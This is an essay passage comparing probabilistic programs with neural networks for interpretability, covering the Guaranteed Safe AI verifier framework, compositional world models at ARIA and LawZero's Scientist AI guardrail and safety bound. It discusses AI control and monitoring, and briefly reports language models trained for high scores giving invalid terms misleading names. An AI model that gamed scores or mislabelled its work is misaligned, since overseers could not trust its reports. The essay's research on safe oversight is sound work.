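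Readers depend less on some names because the code defines them completely. If somebody renames `periodic(12)` as `x7(12)` in a program for monthly sales, a reader can still tell from the definition of `x7` that it repeats every 12 months, though not that the December peak comes from Christmas shopping. One defender of probabilistic models similarly argued that if researchers found a neural network running a known inference algorithm on a large diagram of causes, they would count it as great progress, even before they knew what the causes were. With a probabilistic program, they know this much from the start.

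Finally, people can test what a variable means. Suppose the engineer suspects that `heat` tracks power surges, which in this factory have nothing to do with the weather. About 56% of one machine's alarms should occur during heat waves if the variable means heat, but only 10% if it means surges. If six of the next ten alarms occurred during heat waves, that result would be about 1,800 times as probable under the first meaning as under the second.

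If the two causes tend to occur together, for example because air conditioners overload the power supply on hot days, the engineer has to intervene as well as measure. She can warm the sensor on a cool day and see whether the alarm goes off more often.

Wentworth replied to one critic that researchers can intervene on neural networks too, so such tests don't set programs apart in principle. But they are easier to design for a program, because an engineer can tell from a variable's name what to test and can use a generative model to predict what data to expect when the variable changes.

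### When a machine invents the variable

A learned program can keep names that people already use for real things. BayesDB's models, for example, keep the data's column names, and only the clusters are unnamed.

A language model would also name the clusters, but nobody has connected those names to measurements. Suppose it writes the program for two machines and includes a hidden cause called `heat`, although the factory's records contain no temperatures. The engine then estimates from the alarms how common this cause is and how strongly it acts. If power surges cause most of the joint alarms, the fitted variable will track surges but still be called `heat`. An engineer who edits the program to model adding a heat shield will then wrongly expect the joint alarms to stop. Reasoning shortcuts cause the same mismatch between names and what they represent in neural predicates, and language models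 trained for high scores have given invalid terms names like "regularisation".

Structure helps more than names do here, provided that people designed the language. A search through programs for time series can combine trends and repeating patterns in odd ways, but each component keeps its usual meaning. The tests also work as well as before, but each one needs data about the thing named, and somebody has to run one for every variable that matters.

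Wentworth's comparison is therefore about right for a single latent variable that a machine has learned and named. It is too pessimistic about programs in a language that people designed, and even more so about programs that people wrote. But this advantage depends on people having time to check the names, and they would not have time to do that for a program with a million learned variables.

### How many parts a general model would need

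In *Inscrutability was always inevitable, right?*, Byrnes (2025) considered two ways to give a general AI system facts such as "tires are usually black". Its developers could write them directly into the source code, but the code would be too long for anyone to understand, because it would have to cover details such as the many types of tire, the ones that aren't black, and how black ones look when muddy. Otherwise, a learning algorithm would have to discover the facts. That algorithm might be short and clear, but so was the one that trained GPT-3, and reading it reveals very little about what GPT-3 learned.

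An option between these two is for people to design the format in which the machine stores its knowledge and let the machine fill it in, as BayesDB does with tables. Some participants in the discussion of the question hoped for something like this, with each concept having a known form even if there were a billion concepts, too many for anyone to read. A person who noticed a mistake about tires would look up the entry for tires and correct it. She could do this only if the names were trustworthy, and it would help only if she could also foresee what else her correction would change.

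Another participant thought that opaque systems were bound to win. Since the 1990s, methods that weigh huge quantities of numbers have beaten handwritten rules in vision and language, and the participant expected any system that turns a large set of numbers into a probability distribution to end up resembling a giant matrix. This history is a good reason to expect opaque systems to perform better, but, as someone else replied, people could still agree to use something safer that works less well. Others would accept an unreadable model of the world as long as people could read the system's goals.

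In an earlier reply to Wentworth, Byrnes used numbers to illustrate the problem of scale. If a task takes 5 unlabelled parameters in a probabilistic program and 5,000 in a neural network, the program is obviously easier to understand. If the program needs a trillion parameters and the network a quadrillion, the ratio is still 1,000, but reading the program at one second per parameter would take about 32,000 years. Byrnes agreed that the program might still be more readable than the network, but thought that this would hardly matter.

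Even the factor of 1,000 may be too favorable to programs. According to one reply in the same exchange, a flexible probabilistic model generally needs about as many parameters as a neural network. It needs far fewer only if people understand the process well, as in a physics experiment, or if the data are so noisy that a simple model captures everything that can be learned. A general AI system would have to handle many subjects that meet neither condition.

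A researcher in probabilistic programming answered by citing three large programs: the Unity game engine, which simulates physical scenes; RenderMan, which Pixar uses to turn descriptions of scenes into pictures; and GLEAMviz, which simulates epidemics across the world. Each is too complicated for any one person to understand, yet people can find and change the part they need. These examples show that a useful model can be large and still readable in pieces. But people wrote these programs, so almost every part had an author who knew what it was for.

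Byrnes accepted that readable models can be useful, but he claimed that a model simple enough to read would be too simple for a general AI system, which would need to know about tires, social customs and when to try a particular inequality in a proof. He expected a learned program of that size to be very hard to read too, though less so than a neural network.

Language models have since weakened one part of his argument, because they can write a name and a comment for every part of a very large program. But they can't ensure that the names are accurate, and nobody could check a billion names by hand. People could check a random sample, or only the parts relevant to a particular decision. A sample would give a fair estimate of how many names are wrong, but it could easily miss a wrong name that matters for the next edit.

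### Where simple models are enough

Scallan (2026), in *On Rashomon sets, the mathematics of simplicity*, interviewed Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist who argues that people often use opaque models for no good reason. Rudin once worked with Con Edison to predict failures in New York City's power grid from barely intelligible repair tickets and cable records going back to the 1880s. Her first model, a black box, recommended repairs that made no sense. She then switched to very simple models and showed them to the company's engineers, who found mistakes in both the models and the data. After these corrections, the simple models were much more accurate than the black box.

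This is close to what the satellite analyst wants to do. It also suggests that a readable model can be the more accurate one, if people who know the subject use it to find mistakes in the data.

Rudin and her collaborators have also proved several results about why simple models often do well. When outcomes are noisy, as with loan defaults, reoffending and many medical problems, the data can't support a very complicated model. If two models predict loan defaults with 72% and 73% accuracy on 1,000 past loans, each figure is uncertain by about 1.4 percentage points, so there are too few records to tell which model is better. Noisy outcomes therefore leave many different models that fit about equally well. Rudin calls them the Rashomon set, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. The larger this set, the more likely it is to contain a simple model.

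But the same argument creates a difficulty for people who edit models. If heat waves and power surges often coincide, one simple program might use heat to explain the alarms and another might use surges, and both could predict alarms equally well. Their predictions about the effect of a heat shield would be completely different. Rudin recommends checking the whole set of good models to see which variables matter in all of them, in some or in none. The engineer would then learn that the data can't separate heat from surges and that she needs an experiment.

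The argument is weaker when the data contain little noise. People can say what most photographs show with very few mistakes, so a large collection of labelled photographs contains enough information to support a very complicated model. The same is true of much written language. Rudin's case is therefore strong for tables of loans or patients, but much weaker for a general AI system.

Simple models aren't always easy to understand either. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016) questions the common claim that linear models are interpretable and deep networks are not. A linear model multiplies each input by a coefficient and adds up the results. The arithmetic is easy to follow, but nobody can keep the whole sum in mind when there are 5,000 inputs. Even a single coefficient is easy to misread, as happened when language models suggested priors for house prices.

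### Checking an AI against a readable model

Some researchers have responded to the problem of scale by moving the readable part outside the AI. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, allow the AI itself to remain a black box, but require a quantitative guarantee about its behaviour. The guarantee comes from three components:

1. The **world model** describes how the AI's outputs affect the world.
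2. The **safety specification** states which effects are acceptable.
3. The **verifier** proves that the AI, or a particular output, meets the specification according to the world model, or at least puts a limit on the probability that it doesn't.

Suppose an AI proposes turning off a factory's cooling system at night to save power. The specification might require the chance of a fire to stay below one in a million per night. The world model would describe how the machines heat up and what a fault could do, and the verifier would use it to check the proposal against the specification. An engineer would have to understand the world model and the specification, but not the AI's weights.

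Dalrymple and colleagues rank possible world models by how much safety each would provide if it worked.

| Level | World model | What people can examine |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | No explicit assumptions about the world |
| 1 | A trained black-box simulator | Its predictions |
| 2 | A learned system that generates causal models | Whether it gives enough probability to models that people wrote |
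| 3 | Causal models, possibly machine-written | The models themselves, which experts have fully audited |
| 4 | Models proved to be faithful simplifications of physics | The models and the proof |
| 5 | None, because the specification has to hold in every possible world | The specification |

A probabilistic program written by a language model could reach level 2, 3 or possibly 4, depending on how thoroughly people audit it. Even clear code therefore falls short of level 3 if nobody has read it. Dalrymple and colleagues think the main difficulty with such programs would be getting them to predict accurately.

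One proposal for keeping machine-learned theories readable is to favour those that software can translate into English and back with few errors. This would rule out a program too tangled to describe. It would not catch a misleading name, such as a variable called `heat` that tracks power surges, because the English version would also say "heat" and would translate back into the same code.

They doubt that anyone can write a model of human behaviour that is both readable and highly accurate. They propose listing what people might do, without assigning probabilities, and requiring a proof that covers every possibility. In the factory, the night guard might investigate an alarm or ignore it, and the plan would have to be safe in both cases. The model stays short because it doesn't try to predict what the guard will do. But the verifier will reject plans that are safe only if people behave as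 they usually do.

The specification also has a naming problem. Words such as "harm" are hard to define in code, and one proposed kind of specification leaves them to neural networks, called neural predicates, inside a logical formula. The formula can be readable even if what the network classifies as harm differs from what we mean by the word.

Critics object that the world may be too complex for any sufficiently accurate model. Dalrymple and colleagues give three replies. One is that the guarantee can include the model's own uncertainty. If the model is wrong with probability at most *ε* at each step, a plan that it shows to be safe for *n* steps is safe in reality with a probability of at least

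(1 − *ε*)ⁿ

With *ε* = 0.1%, this gives 90% after 100 steps but only 37% after 1,000. To guarantee 99% over 1,000 steps, *ε* must be about 1 in 100,000. The guarantee accounts for the model's weaknesses, but as the number of steps grows, it soon becomes too weak to be useful unless the model is extremely accurate.

Another reply is that an AI could carry out a complicated and dangerous plan only if accurate world models were possible. This seems right, but it doesn't show that such models can be readable. The AI might predict the world very well using knowledge stored only in its weights, which is what Byrnes expects.

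The third is that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. That is an advantage as long as the assumptions are few enough for people to review.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* is a position paper that argues for this kind of system but doesn't build one. It points to world models that engineers have written for aircraft controllers and self-driving cars, and to scientists' simulators of epidemics and particle collisions. Each covers a limited subject. Dalrymple and colleagues concede that people may not be able to write accurate enough models of human users, ecosystems or the world economy by hand.

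Dalrymple developed a version of the plan in Safeguarded AI, a programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). This version handles large models through compositional modelling, which means building them from smaller models that connect in precisely defined ways. Scientists already do something similar when they describe a fluid as made of molecules and molecules as made of atoms. An engineer can then design a pipe without considering the atoms.

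In the factory, one module could describe the weather and pass only the temperature to a second module that describes the alarms. An expert could then revise the weather module without reading the alarm module. Modules could also declare their units, so that a satellite's period in hours couldn't enter a calculation that expects minutes. But even with precise connections, an edit to one module can still change results in another. Shielding one machine's sensor would change the probability of a fault in the other machine, even if each machine had its own module.

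### Scientist AI

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Scientist AI" that explains the world and makes predictions without pursuing goals. People could use it for research, or as a guardrail that blocks another AI's actions if they are too likely to cause harm.

The proposal divides the system into two parts. A world model generates many possible theories, each with named causes and effects, and gives each theory a probability. An inference machine, a neural network trained partly on data simulated from these theories, answers questions. People could read the theories. The paper accepts that the inference machine's quick answers will generally remain uninterpretable, though users could ask for increasingly detailed explanations. Amortized inference divides the work in the same way, but here a machine also writes the program.

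Bengio and colleagues respond to the problem of scale by arguing that describing how the world works takes much less information than answering questions about it. The rules of Go fit on a page of code, but playing the game well takes a large neural network. The basic equations of physics are short, but predicting a molecule's properties from them can require enormous computation.

These are favourable examples, since people invented the rules of Go and physicists look for laws that apply everywhere. A computer couldn't feasibly derive facts about tires and social customs from a page of rules. The paper explains that a system with limited computing power would need separate theories for chemistry and biology, because it couldn't work out everything from quantum physics. Each theory might be readable, but there would be a great many of them.

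The proposal also relies on a prior that favours short theories. Each extra bit in a theory's description halves its prior probability, so ten extra bits divide it by 1,024. According to *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, this should favour theories made of many simple mechanisms, each with only a few variables. A theory could contain the weights of a small neural network, but only as a last resort, because the weights take so many bits to describe.

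With enough data, however, the posterior can favour the last resort, a neural network, over a readable theory. Suppose a network with 1,000 weights takes 16,000 more bits to describe than the best readable theory. If it predicts each photograph 0.1 bits better, it gains 1,000 bits on 10,000 photographs, far too few to make up the difference. On a million photographs it gains 100,000 bits, and the posterior strongly favours it. The prior therefore keeps theories readable when data are scarce or when a short explanation predicts about as well as the network.

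LawZero, a nonprofit that Bengio founded in Montreal in 2025, has since developed the design further. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes a version in which every variable is a statement in ordinary language that is either true or false. A neural network, the Predictor, estimates the probability of one statement given others. A second model, the Explainer, can propose intermediate statements that help answer a question.

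Before training, the system would separate what people said from what is true. "A clerk entered a period of 24 minutes" is a fact about the catalogue, even though the period is wrong. "The satellite's period is 24 minutes" becomes a latent variable, and the Predictor has to work out how probable it is. The analyst made the same distinction when she added a line about how clerks record periods, but the system would apply it to all the training data.

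The Predictor reads the words in each statement, so renaming everything at random, such as replacing "heat wave" with "x7", would generally change its estimates and the system's answers. Wentworth's objection in its original form therefore doesn't apply. But the connection between the words and the world is in the Predictor's weights, where nobody can read it. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that wording alone can't anchor a statement's meaning and that the pattern of evidence has to do so.

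The 2026 paper assumes that true facts will usually be the best explanation for reports, because one fact can explain many reports. If ten catalogues agree on a period, the simplest explanation is often that the period is correct. But nine of them may have copied the first, in which case the best explanation is what the first catalogue said. The paper presents this as an assumption to test.

The statements in an explanation also have to agree with one another. Suppose the system says that after an alarm, there is a 56.1% chance of a heat wave, and that the chance of a fault is 5.8% with a heat wave and 64.8% without one. These figures imply that the overall chance of a fault is

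0.561 × 0.058 + 0.439 × 0.648 = 0.317

If the system nevertheless put the chance of a fault at 10%, its answers would be inconsistent, and training would penalise this. An engineer could check the sum herself. Such checks make it harder to give a plausible explanation that doesn't support the answer, but they can't detect a system that consistently uses "heat wave" for power surges.

Some of the Predictor's knowledge might never appear in its statements at all. Getting a model to report everything it knows is called the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, and Bengio and colleagues say that their design solves it only in part. Their safety argument therefore doesn't depend on people reading every belief. It limits the probability that training produces a dangerous Predictor:

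P(dangerous) ≤ *C* × *R*

Here *R* is the largest share of dangerous Predictors among randomly initialised ones at any given level of training error, and *C* is the largest factor by which training could multiply that share. For illustration, if *R* were one in a billion and *C* were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a million. The paper argues that *R* is tiny because serious harm would take many coordinated wrong answers, and that *C* is small because training never rewards the Predictor for what happens after it gives an answer. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes the result as a formal case that rests on assumptions, and says the team has proposed experiments to test them. The argument doesn't cover honest mistakes or deliberate misuse.

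Much of this system still has to be built. The 2025 paper noted that researchers had tried its methods for learning theories only in narrow subjects, with networks much smaller than the leading ones. The 2026 paper lists requirements for the step that separates claims from facts, but doesn't give a complete algorithm for it. LawZero already describes the reasoning of Scientist AI as "interpretable and auditable", but so far that describes only the design. LawZero (2026) announced in July that NVIDIA had donated computing resources for training and evaluating core components at scale. According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, a favourable magazine article from November 2026, LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027.
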